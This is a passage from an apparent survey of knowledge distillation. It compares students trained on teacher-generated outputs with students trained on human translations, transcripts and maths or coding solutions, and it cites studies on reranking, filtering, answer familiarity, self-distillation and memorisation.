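In the German–English results, the student trained on selected passages scored 4.0 on MetricX, where lower is better, and the student trained on crawled pairs scored 5.6. But the student trained on selected passages did slightly worse on BLEURT and on two versions of COMET. MetricX, the only measure on which it did better, is also the one most similar to the measure used to select its training data. The student trained on first answers, which were not selected using any measure, beat the student trained on crawled pairs on all four measures.

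COMET is not fully independent either, because it was also trained on human ratings of translations and may share some of the others' biases. Only human judges could settle the question, and this study used none. But Finkelstein and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Markus Freitag and others in which experts preferred minimum Bayes risk translations to beam-search ones.

### Reranking translations of the same sentences

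Setiawan (2023), in *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking*, compared human and teacher translations of the same sentences. The teacher, an ensemble of four large Transformers, used beam search to list its best translations. A second ensemble, which generates sentences from the last word to the first, added its own list to make the candidates more varied.

On a test set, the teacher's top translations scored 58.8 BLEU. Always picking the best candidate from the list would have scored 67.5, and always picking the worst would have scored 41.3. Setiawan therefore ranked the candidates by a weighted sum of scores from many models, with weights tuned to give high BLEU on an earlier test set. Of 72 scoring models, he kept the five with the largest weights, and the translations they selected scored 60.3. One of the five was a translation model with 4.7 billion parameters and far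 more training data than the teacher.

The German–English students had 68 million parameters. With the same 91 million source sentences, they scored as follows on another test set:

| Targets | Student's BLEU |
|---|---|
| Human translations | 48.8 |
| Teacher's candidate nearest the human translation | 49.3 |
| Teacher's top translation | 49.6 |
| Reranked translation | 50.0 |

The teacher's top translation accounts for 0.8 of the 1.2 points gained, and reranking adds the other 0.4. Changing the source text made more difference. When the student trained on 54 million sentences from a more suitable subject area, with no human translations, it reached 50.9 with the teacher's top translations and 52.2 with reranked ones. Part of a teacher's value is therefore that it can label inputs that have no human labels, which gives more freedom in choosing the training data.

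BLEU was used both to tune the ranking and to evaluate the students. In this last comparison, reranking raised BLEU by 1.3 points but COMET by only 0.2. COMET rose by 1.4 for English–German and 6.0 for Chinese–English, though, so the gain is not just an artefact of BLEU. Some of the gain may come from the large translation model used in the ranking, since a model can pass on extra knowledge by choosing among answers that another model wrote.

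### Speech, where usually one transcript is right

A sentence has many good translations, but a recording usually has one correct transcript, apart from choices such as writing "15" or "fifteen" and keeping or dropping an "um". Simplification of the targets therefore explains less in speech recognition. Researchers score recognisers by word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a percentage of the words in the reference transcript.

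*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Model Compression...* (Mun'im, Inoue and Shinoda, 2018) applied Kim and Rush's method to 81 hours of recorded sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The teacher had 16.8 million parameters and an error rate of 15.3%. A student with 6.1 million parameters had an error rate of 21.8% after training on human transcripts and 20.5% after training on the teacher's top transcripts. For a student with 1.7 million parameters, the rates were 28.7% and 26.1%.

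Training on five teacher transcripts of each recording helped the smaller student much more, lowering its error rate to 22.3%. Better answers can't explain this gain, because several slightly different transcripts of one recording must contain errors. Mun'im and colleagues suggest that the inaccuracies keep the student from overfitting, which fits the regularisation explanation and the small dataset. But they tried several settings, reported test-set results for all of them, and sometimes used test results to decide when to stop training, so the best figures are probably a little optimistic.

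In *Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label*, a later study with far more data, Hwang, Sim and colleagues at Google (2022) trained a recogniser with 155 million parameters on 575,000 hours of speech. The model had to transcribe speech almost as it arrived. Training it on a teacher's transcripts instead of the original transcripts of the same recordings cut its error rate from 5.9% to 5.1% on voice searches, and from 3.2% to 2.6% on longer, mostly conversational speech. In a test with users, the model trained on the teacher's transcripts won 30 comparisons and lost 8.

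The teacher had advantages over both the student and the human transcripts. It had 600 million parameters, could use the rest of a recording when transcribing each word, and had also been trained on 1.15 million hours of untranscribed speech. A separate model removed low-confidence transcripts from the teacher's output. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the teacher's transcripts are more consistent than human ones, but they don't measure consistency directly.

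The "human" transcripts also came from two sources. People transcribed about 133,000 hours, and the other 440,000 hours were YouTube audio with transcripts that came from the videos and had passed a confidence filter. The teacher may mainly have improved on the YouTube transcripts. The paper also describes the better recogniser as the original one trained further with the teacher's transcripts, so longer training may have contributed to its better results.

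The gap narrowed when Hwang and colleagues used the original transcripts differently, training the student further to minimise its expected number of word errors. Its error rates fell to 5.5% and 2.9%. They also warn against removing people altogether, because successive models that learn only from each other's transcripts can reinforce their own mistakes.

### Filters that need human transcripts and filters that don't

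In *Distil-Whisper*, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) compressed OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper from 1,550 to 756 million parameters. They combined nine public datasets totalling 21,170 hours and replaced the human transcripts with Whisper's. One benefit was uniform formatting, because the human transcripts followed different conventions in each dataset. They trained the smaller model to match both Whisper's word probabilities and its transcripts. It came within one percentage point of Whisper's error rate on new kinds of recordings and ran 5.8 times faster.

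Because Whisper sometimes invents text, each of its transcripts was compared with the human one, and the recording was discarded if the two differed by more than a set error rate. Differences in punctuation and number format did not count. This filter removes recordings that Whisper got wrong, but also those where Whisper was right and the human transcript was wrong. A student trained on the remaining recordings can gain from cleaner data and consistent formatting, but it learns little from Whisper's corrections of human mistakes. Students trained on transcripts from greedy decoding and from beam search were about equally good, as one would expect if a recording usually has only one good transcript.

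When a model transcribes new recordings, developers have no human transcripts to check its output against. *uDistil-Whisper* (2024) proposes filters for this case. *Granary* (2025), a dataset of speech in 25 European languages, starts with about 1.06 million hours transcribed by Whisper and keeps 643,000 after filtering. For Thai, *Typhoon ASR Real-time* (2026) describes a pipeline that compares the transcripts of several systems. People correct the difficult cases, and the remaining transcripts go straight into the training set.

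*OLMoASR* takes the opposite approach and removes web transcripts that look machine-made, citing earlier evidence that recognisers trained on automatic transcripts do worse. It still uses automatic transcripts to find bad data, since a large disagreement between the two transcripts suggests that the web transcript doesn't match the recording.

### Human and machine transcripts of the same recordings

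Prakash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM*, tested both kinds of transcript on the same audio. They transcribed each recording with three recognisers and combined the results in three ways: a word-by-word vote, a language model that wrote a corrected version from the three transcripts with their disagreements marked, and a model that also took the audio as input.

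The students had 65 million parameters and were trained on either 960 hours of audiobooks or 1,410 hours of conversations about banking, insurance, retail and telecoms. The table gives their word error rates in per cent.

| Test recordings | Human transcripts | Vote | Correction from text | Correction from text and audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 3.40 | 3.38 | 3.87 | 3.22 |
| Audiobooks, other | 8.32 | 8.44 | 8.93 | 8.34 |
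| Banking | 9.0 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Insurance | 8.2 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Retail | 11.2 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| Telecoms | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 8.6 |

The correction method that used the audio beat human transcripts on five of the six test sets, by 0.3 points at most. The vote roughly matched human transcripts on audiobooks but was more than a point worse on every set of conversations. Machine transcripts can therefore replace human ones with almost no loss or a small gain, if the method that produces them is good enough.

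The best method's transcripts of the training conversations differed from the human ones in 9.3% of words. Yet students trained on them made slightly fewer errors than students trained on the human transcripts, even when judged against human transcripts. Some of the differences may be the transcribers' mistakes, or the students may have averaged out the machine's mistakes. The method still relied on human work, because its correcting model had learned from 289 hours of human transcripts from the same collection and could have picked up the transcribers' conventions.

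A similar test is now possible for lip-reading. *VSRo-200* (2026), a Romanian dataset, has both human and machine transcripts for 100 hours of video.

### Filtering the labels of a weak teacher

A teacher can provide useful labels without being better than people overall, if a filter can find the cases where it is right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a small language model to label examples for larger ones. Their filter is a small network, trained on a separate set of examples with known answers, that uses the teacher's internal state after its last word to estimate the probability that its answer is correct. The larger models then train only on the answers with the highest estimates.

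The tasks were multiple-choice questions, maths problems and chess puzzles. In one chess experiment, two students each learned from datasets of six sizes, from 500 to 50,000 puzzles. The filtered labels beat an equal number of correct labels in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. With 500 or 1,000 puzzles, students trained on either kind of label solved less than 2% of the test puzzles. With 10,000 or more, the filtered labels did better in three comparisons and worse in three.

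Uzunoğlu and colleagues' main experiments had more balanced results. Across 21 combinations of task, teacher and student, the filtered labels did significantly better in 5, the correct labels did significantly better in 7, and there was no clear difference in 9. Matching correct labels is still impressive when the teacher is so weak. On chess, a 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of the puzzles after training on labels from a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher that solved 6.9%, and 39.9% after training on correct labels.

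That advantage comes mostly from the choice of puzzles. The filter picked 50,000 puzzles from a larger pool, while the correct labels belonged to puzzles it had not picked. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the dataset's, the student solved 43.6%, half a point less than with the teacher's moves and 3.7 points more than with ordinary training on correct labels.

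The replacement changed fewer than 5% of the labels. In many of these cases the teacher's move was also good, and according to the chess program Stockfish, two-thirds of them led to checkmate. The dataset accepts only one move per puzzle, so a few of its "errors" are acceptable moves that it doesn't list.

The filter also favours easier puzzles, but this does not explain the result for the largest student. That student scored 35.9% when trained on a random sample with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the filtered data, labelled by the unfiltered teacher, compared with 38.1% for an ordinary random sample.

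## Maths and coding answers written by a language model instead of by people

The crawled translations and web transcripts that teachers improved on were often wrong. Standard maths and coding datasets are more reliable, because people wrote the solutions carefully and a program can check most of the results. Even so, language models often learn more from another model's solutions. Ren and colleagues measured this difference when they proposed the familiarity explanation.

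### The same questions, answered by people or by a model

The students were Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, which could already follow instructions and were fine-tuned on five datasets. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and the algebra part of MATH contains harder maths problems. ECQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, each with a written explanation of the right option. Training used 1,000 questions from each of these three. MBPP (374 training problems) and HumanEval (82 at a time) contain short Python programming problems.

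The students trained on the same questions, with answers from the people who built the dataset, from GPT-4 or from Claude 3.5. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were given only the question, plus the correct option for ECQA, and the paper describes no step that removed their wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of new questions of the same kind that each student answered correctly.

| Task | Student | Untrained | Human answers | GPT-4 answers | Claude answers |
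|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Mistral | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| | Llama | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| Algebra | Mistral | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| | Llama | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| Everyday questions | Mistral | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| | Llama | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Python, HumanEval | Mistral | – | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| | Llama | – | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |
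| Python, MBPP | Mistral | – | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| | Llama | – | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |

Training on 1,000 GPT-4 solutions improved Mistral by 18 points on school maths, compared with 2 points for 1,000 human solutions. Llama gained much less, and practically nothing in coding. Its MBPP scores differed by one or two problems out of 500, and on HumanEval it solved one more problem after training on human programs than on Claude's.

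Training on one task also changed the students' scores on others. Training on human algebra solutions cut Mistral's score on school maths from 41.3% to 26.4%, while training on GPT-4's raised it to 55.3%. Llama's school maths score fell from 35.0% to 13.2% after training on the human explanations in ECQA, but rose to 37.9% after training on GPT-4's. The human explanations average 74 tokens and GPT-4's 177, so students trained on the human ones may have learned to answer briefly and stopped working problems out.

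In some of these cross-task tests, models did better after training on human answers. Llama solved 36.0% of the school maths problems after training on human algebra solutions, against 35.0% with GPT-4's solutions and 31.7% with Claude's. After training on human school maths solutions, it solved 14.1% of the algebra problems, against 12.8% with GPT-4's and 11.0% with Claude's. Mistral also did slightly better on algebra after training on the human programs in HumanEval (19.1%) than after training on GPT-4's (16.3%) or Claude's (18.1%). These are small differences between single scores, and any one of them could be due to chance.

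### Why familiar answers might teach more

Before any fine-tuning, both students assigned much higher probability to the model-written answers than to the human ones. On the algebra solutions, Mistral's perplexity was 5.83 for the human versions (an average probability of about 17% per token) and 2.20 for GPT-4's (about 45%). On the ECQA explanations, it was 51.3 for the human versions and 6.35 for the model-written ones. Ren and colleagues suggest that language models write alike because they learned from overlapping text, and perhaps because different models come to represent the world in similar ways.

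Fine-tuning adjusts the student most on tokens to which it gave low probability. If many of those tokens reflect a textbook author's habits instead of the mathematics, much of the training goes into changing how the student writes, which can disturb skills it already has. The familiarity explanation would therefore account for both the small gains and the damage to other tasks. The simplification explanation is different because it concerns how much the targets vary among themselves, so answers in a strange but rigid format would be simple but unfamiliar.

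Ren and colleagues' set-up may favour answers that are already familiar to the student. They trained only a small set of added parameters, so the student could not move far from its original behaviour, and 1,000 examples are few for learning a new way of writing.

### Detail, wording and correctness

GPT-4's solutions are also longer and spell out more steps, and many researchers had thought this was why they work. To separate the effect of detail from that of style, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 write the training solutions in several ways. The table gives Mistral's results on the two maths tasks.

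| Version of the solutions | School maths score | Perplexity | Tokens | Algebra score | Perplexity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 43.4 | 4.54 | 129 | 20.6 | 5.83 | 163 |
| GPT-4's own | 59.7 | 2.35 | 180 | 30.2 | 2.20 | 329 |
| GPT-4's own, told to go step by step | 57.4 | 2.27 | 283 | 23.9 | 2.25 | 452 |
| Human, reworded by GPT-4 | 47.1 | 4.77 | 157 | 31.0 | 3.51 | 267 |
| Human, with GPT-4 adding steps in the human style | 50.6 | 2.59 | 315 | 22.3 | 2.62 | 484 |

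Adding detail in the human style produced the longest solutions, but students trained on them scored 8 to 9 points lower than students trained on GPT-4's own shorter solutions, so more detail alone is not enough.

Perplexity doesn't explain these results either. The expanded human solutions had a perplexity for Mistral almost as low as that of GPT-4's own solutions (2.59 against 2.35 on school maths), but training on them improved Mistral much less. In algebra, training on reworded human solutions (perplexity 3.51) gave the best score, 7 points higher than training on step-by-step solutions (perplexity 2.25). Rewording keeps the human solution's correct result, which may matter more in algebra, where GPT-4 probably makes more mistakes.

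In a cleaner test, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers. For each question, they put the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the more familiar one, in one training set and the other version in a second. Training on the lower-perplexity set gave the better score in all 12 comparisons of teacher, student and task. Mistral trained on GPT-4's answers scored 60.0% with the lower-perplexity set and 54.7% with the other on school maths, and 30.3% and 23.1% on algebra. Nobody checked whether paraphrasing had introduced errors, but such a consistent result is good evidence that the wording matters.

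The same test suggests that wording explains only part of the gain. GPT-4's unfamiliar school maths answers had a higher perplexity than the human solutions (5.58 against 4.54), but Mistral still scored 11 points more after training on them than after training on the human solutions. Unfamiliar wording lowered the score by about 5 points, a third of the gap between training on human answers and training on GPT-4 answers.

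Other differences between human and model solutions could explain some of the remainder. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares both kinds of solution for 4,895 difficult problems and reports systematic differences in strategy, which rewording would not remove. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) points out that people usually write up a solution after finding it, and often state a conclusion before the steps that support it.

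In that work, students trained on human solutions did much worse on single answers than students trained on ordinary model-written solutions, but about as well when the final answer was the majority vote of 64 attempts. Voting removes inconsistency, so the first group seems to have learned about as much mathematics but applied it less reliably. The paper suggests that the varied style of a small human dataset is partly responsible, which fits the simplification explanation better than the familiarity one.

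### The student rewrites the human answers itself

GPT-4 is far better at maths than either student, so its answers could also help by adding knowledge the students lack. To remove that advantage, Ren and colleagues had Mistral reword the human solutions. They showed it two examples of its own correct answers beside the human ones, then gave it each training question with the human solution to rewrite. They kept only the rewrites that ended in the right answer, which were 73.7% of those for school maths, 91.2% for ECQA and 24% for algebra.

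Mistral scored 51.0% on school maths after training on its own rewrites of the human solutions, against 43.4% after training on the originals. This improvement was nearly half of the gain from training on GPT-4's answers, and it required no stronger model. On ECQA the gain was one point. In algebra, Mistral scored 19.6% with the rewrites, slightly below the 20.6% with the full human set but above the 17.4% with human solutions to the same 240 problems. The school maths comparison had no matched subset, so the filter may have helped by dropping problems that Mistral could not handle. Llama could not do the rewriting. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) proposes the same kind of rewriting as a general method.

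In a further experiment, the student answered each question and GPT-4 corrected its mistakes with as few changes as possible. When Mistral was the student, the edited answers were shorter than GPT-4's own and worked about as well for training, with scores of 56.2% against 59.7% on school maths and 31.4% against 30.2% on algebra. But Mistral scored higher on three of the five tasks when it was trained on Llama's edited answers instead of its own, although Llama's had higher average perplexity (3.51 against 2.47). The benefit may come more from the way language models generally write than from the student's particular style.

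### Choosing answers by their probability under the student

If a student learns more from familiar answers, a developer with several answers to each question could keep only those to which the student assigns the highest probability. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes such a method. In one comparison, a student trained on 350,000 selected answers averaged 35.9 on six tests, against 33.2 for a student trained on all 1.58 million.

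A follow-up paper, *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025), shows that perplexity is an imperfect measure of how familiar an answer is to the student. A repetitive or formulaic answer gets a low perplexity because each token is easy to predict from the ones before it, even if the student would never have begun such an answer. An answer also gets a high perplexity when the student would have said the same thing in other words. Ren, Chen and Liu instead put one of the student's own answers to another question into the prompt as a style example, and then measure the perplexity of the candidate answer.

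In one case, Mistral scored 62.7% on school maths after training on step-by-step answers and 59.2% after training on Claude's direct answers. Ordinary perplexity was lower for Claude's answers (1.96 against 2.09), but the revised measure was lower for the step-by-step answers (2.26 against 2.45), correctly identifying the better training data. Over many tasks and three students, choosing the source of answers with the revised measure gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for the average source. This gain is modest, and none of the sources in this comparison consisted of unedited human answers.

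Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, found that students sometimes do better when trained on less familiar answers. Two teachers, with 72 and 27 billion parameters, answered 12,000 maths problems. Each student then trained on either the most or the least probable answer to each problem, as judged by the student's own probabilities. The table shows how many of ten tests each choice scored better on.

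| Student | After one pass: probable / improbable / tied | After five passes: probable / improbable / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 1 |
| 3 billion | 10 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| 4 billion | 10 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 3 / 1 |
| 7 billion | 8 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 6 / 1 |
| 8 billion | 9 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 9 / 0 |

After one pass through the data, every student did better when trained on probable answers. After five passes, the two largest students did better on most tests when trained on improbable ones. The smaller students often failed to learn from improbable answers and fell into repetition. Improbable answers moved the 3-billion-parameter student's writing closer to the teacher's but lowered its accuracy on all ten tests.

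Dang and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear model like Phuong and Lampert's, but add a limit on what the student can represent. A student starts with weights $\mathbf{w}_0$, the teacher has weights $\mathbf{w}_*$, and training on the teacher's soft targets ends at

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbf{w}_0 + P(\mathbf{w}_* - \mathbf{w}_0)$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of the difference that the training inputs reveal and the student can represent. Suppose the teacher's weights are (1, 2) and the student starts at (0, 0). With enough varied inputs, a capable student ends at (1, 2), but one that cannot use the second feature ends at (1, 0). By analogy, improbable answers contain more new information, but only a capable student can learn it.

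These students also differ in prior training, which may explain part of the reversal. The 7-billion-parameter student is a specialised maths model, and the 4- and 8-billion ones belong to a newer generation than the others. The scores are also the best of up to 20 checkpoints, on tests where a single problem can be worth more than three points. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiar answers are always better. Familiar answers seem to help when the student is small or the training is short, and Ren and colleagues trained fairly small students on 1,000 examples.

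### What a correctness check adds

A student's own answers are as familiar as any text can be, but they contain nothing it doesn't already know. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, make them useful by discarding the wrong ones. Their procedure, applied to Google's PaLM 2 models, has three steps:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 coding problems.
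2. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the code on test cases, and discards the failures.
3. The original model trains on up to ten of the surviving solutions per problem, and the improved model writes the solutions for the next round.

Let $p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})$ be the probability that the model writes solution $\mathbf{y}$ to problem $\mathbf{x}$, and let $r$ be 1 if the solution passes the check and 0 otherwise. The surviving solutions follow the distribution

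$$q(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})\,r(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})}{\sum_{\mathbf{y}'}p(\mathbf{y}'\mid\mathbf{x})\,r(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}')}$$

Suppose the model solves a problem by one valid method 20% of the time, by another 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 70%. The check removes the mistakes, so the two methods make up two-thirds and one-third of the training data. Without the check, the training data would follow the model's existing distribution, and the model would learn nothing from it except by chance, however many samples it contained.

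All the new information therefore comes from the check, and ultimately from whoever supplied the correct answers or the tests. The amount depends on how often the model succeeds. If 30% of its solutions are right, learning that a particular one is right gives $\log_2(1/0.3)$, or about 1.7 bits. At 95% it gives less than 0.1 bits, and at 0% no solution passes the check. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that the largest gains came on problems the model had solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time.

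Training on model-written solutions raised accuracy on MATH by 5.9 points for the smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the larger, and coding accuracy by 5.6 and 6.4. These gains were substantially larger than those from fine-tuning on human solutions, particularly for the larger model. To make the comparison fairer, Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 maths questions that the model had solved at least once and trained on one solution per question, either human or the model's own. The model's own solutions still gave better results, so the advantage doesn't come only from having ten solutions per question instead of one. The smaller model also learned more from the larger model's solutions, one per question, than from human ones.

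One suggestion is that the model's solutions are closer to its own distribution, which is the familiarity explanation. Both sets in the matched comparison contain only correct solutions to the same questions, so correctness can't easily explain the difference, but length and style still can. More rounds don't always help. A second round lowered the coding scores, probably because the model overfitted the small set of problems.

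The check covers only the final answer. When Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on its own correct answers to the everyday questions in ECQA, it scored 58.6%, against 68.0% with human explanations. Many of its answers had reached the right option through bad reasoning, which is easy when there are only a few options. On algebra, where a lucky guess is unlikely, training on the student's own correct answers gave a score of 25.7%, against 20.6% with human solutions.

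Passing the check also doesn't guarantee that an answer is good to train on. In *Third Eye*, Dutta, Padala and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on verified corrections of the models' own mistakes. They scored each model by its average change in accuracy on similar problems, on different problems of the same type and on general knowledge. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B together, the first update left the average unchanged and the second lowered it by 1.8 points. SmolLM3-3B lost 3.4 points after one update and 7.7 after two. This was a severe test, because each update repeated the solutions to only two problems 400 times in all.

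In the same experiment, students trained on the datasets' reference solutions scored 11.6 points lower than those trained on the models' own verified solutions. Dutta and colleagues do not conclude that reference solutions are inferior, because these contained only 41 to 61% as many tokens as the models' solutions. Students trained on the reference solutions wrote shorter answers, and the share of Llama's programs with syntax errors rose from 1.7% to 18.6%.

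### Human solutions as hints instead of targets

Filtering a model's own attempts yields no training solutions for problems it never solves. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, studied this case using 4,428 olympiad problems and a 4-billion-parameter model. They put part of the human solution in the prompt as a hint and had the model write a full solution from the beginning. They then fine-tuned it on the correct results and on correct solutions it had found unaided, and continued with reinforcement learning.

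This worked better than the alternatives on all three competition tests. Fine-tuning on the human solutions gave much weaker results, both before and after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning only on solutions the model had found unaided sped up learning at first but led to a lower final score, and on the hardest test the model ended below one with no fine-tuning. The human solutions evidently contained knowledge the model lacked, and it learned more from them as hints than as text to copy.

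Two methods published in January 2026 train the student without giving it a finished solution. The teacher is a copy of the same model with the reference answer in its prompt, as in the self-distillation method of Zhu, An and colleagues, but the student learns from the teacher's probabilities on an answer the student wrote, not on the reference. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same references. The table gives average accuracy on three maths competitions. The last column uses the best checkpoint for each competition, which favours the method.

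| Student | Untrained | Fine-tuned on reference solutions | Self-distillation, 100 steps | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 35.8 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 61.2 | 58.6 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 61.8 | 59.8 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Fine-tuning on the references made every student worse, even though a stronger language model had written them, so machine-written answers are not automatically good training data. Zhao and colleagues blame the references' concise style, which shortened the students' reasoning. Style also interfered with self-distillation, because the predictions of the teacher and student copies of the model differed more on connecting words than on the mathematics. The researchers therefore had to cap how much any one word could contribute to the loss.

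*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on medical questions, where the training answers came without reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 31.2% to 23.5% and cut its average response from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens. Self-distillation from the same answers raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened the average response only to 4,180 tokens.

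The advantage depends on how well the model can use a reference in its prompt. On science questions, self-distillation scored below ordinary fine-tuning for a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points above it for a 7-billion one and 7 points above it for a 14-billion one. Llama failed to reword human solutions in Ren and colleagues' experiments, which looks like the same limitation.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested how much of the gain comes from the wording alone. On a task that involves choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of the problems by itself and all of them with the reference in its prompt. Fine-tuning a student on the answers the model wrote with that help worked better than fine-tuning on the references, which supports the idea that a model learns more from its own phrasing. It worked less well than word-by-word feedback on the student's own attempts, but that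 feedback takes about two and a half times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning.

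## What students lose or inherit from a teacher

Most of the scores so far are averages over a test set, and a student can improve its average while making some kinds of mistake more often. In translation, the worst mistakes are fluent sentences that have little to do with the source. They are too rare to change BLEU much, but they can badly mislead a reader.

### Memorised and invented translations

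*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compared students with models of the same size trained on human translations. It covered five translation directions among English, German, Polish and French, with 12 to 48 million sentence pairs each. The teachers were larger Transformers that produced the students' training targets by greedy decoding.

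Every model then translated its own training sentences again, and Dankers and Raunak counted four things:

- **Exact copies** are outputs identical to the human translation in the dataset.
- **Memorised translations** are exact copies that the model also produces from three-quarters of the source sentence or less. One model completed "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" from a Polish phrase that stopped before the mention of football.
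- **Loops** are outputs that repeat the same two words ten or more times when the source doesn't.
- **Shared translations** are outputs that the model gives at least five times, for different source sentences.

The table gives the English–German results, in per cent except for BLEU.

| Measure | Teacher | Student, teacher outputs | Same size, human translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU on new sentences | 33.11 | 32.49 | 30.15 |
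| Exact copies | 12.75 | 11.12 | 10.65 |
| Memorised, as a share of exact copies | 0.875 | 0.627 | 0.356 |
| Shared translations | 0.699 | 0.648 | 0.559 |
| Loops | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.014 |

The student translates better than the model trained on human translations but does worse on the other four measures. Averaged over the five directions, students made 3.4% more exact copies, 57% more memorised translations, 13.8% more shared translations and 31% more loops. These are relative increases from small numbers. In English–German, loops rose from about 14 to 21 in every 100,000 sentences, and in Polish–English they did not rise.

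The increase in memorisation is surprising because the students saw only 18.4% of the human translations, the ones their teachers had reproduced word for word. Sentences that came from the teacher rather than the human data made up 59% of everything the students memorised.

For training pairs whose translation was poor or belonged to a different sentence, the student's own translation scored higher on an automatic quality measure than the same-sized model's, and both scored higher than the teacher's. The teacher had copied the worst pairs least often, so its outputs were a cleaned version of the data, as the noise explanation predicts.

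### Rare words

Suppose translators translate a German word one way 90% of the time and another way 10% of the time, and nothing in the sentence determines which. In 1,000 such sentences, the human data contain the rarer translation about 100 times. A teacher that always outputs its most probable translation never uses the rarer one, even if it has learned its 10% probability exactly. The student then gets no examples of the rarer translation, although it is correct. The rise in perplexity that Kim and Rush measured in 2016 has the same cause.

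Ding, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Lexical Choice in Non-Autoregressive Translation*, measured how training on a teacher's outputs affects the translation of rare words. They defined accuracy as the average probability a model gives to the right translation of a word. They mostly studied parallel models, but also trained two ordinary autoregressive students on English–German. Training on teacher outputs raised the larger student's BLEU from 27.3 to 27.8 but lowered its accuracy on rare words from 72.5% to 68.4%. The smaller student's BLEU rose from 21.6 to 23.5, while its rare-word accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.3%. The share of rare words in the students' output also fell, from 9.2% to 7.8% for the larger and from 10.7% to 7.1% for the smaller.

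A teacher can get a rare word wrong. In one Chinese–English training set, the English place name Newmarket appears three times, always correctly translated. The teacher turned it into "Newmargot", "Newmarquette" and "Newmarquite", so a student trained on its outputs never sees the right name.

To remedy this, Ding and colleagues added a loss term that pulls the student towards the word translations in the human data during the first half of training. In a parallel English–German student, it raised rare-word accuracy from 68.4% to 72.4% and BLEU from 27.0 to 27.8. A follow-up, *Rejuvenating Low-Frequency Words* (2021), pretrained students on the human translations and also distilled in both translation directions. These changes increased the share of rare words in the output by 18% and 26%, and the approach also worked for autoregressive students.

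### Text from one model or from several

Tuned language models can lose variety in the same way. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had language models answer about 13,500 questions that people had already answered in writing. In the single-source dataset, one Llama model wrote every answer. In the multi-source dataset, four models of similar size, including that Llama model, each wrote a quarter. Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and measured their perplexity on human answers to other questions from the same collection.

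| Fine-tuned on | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| Its own answers | 11.04 | 5.86 |
| Answers from four models | 6.88 | 4.42 |
| Human answers | 4.34 | 3.68 |

The smaller model predicted human text worse after training on its own answers and better after training on answers from four models, though even then it did much worse than the model trained on human answers. Training on its own answers hardly affected the larger model, but training on answers from the 8-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity to 6.88.

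The experiment doesn't show that the number of sources caused the difference, because the single source was always a Llama model, and Llama's answers had less varied wording on average than the other models' answers. A dataset written entirely by one of the other models might have done as well as the mixture.

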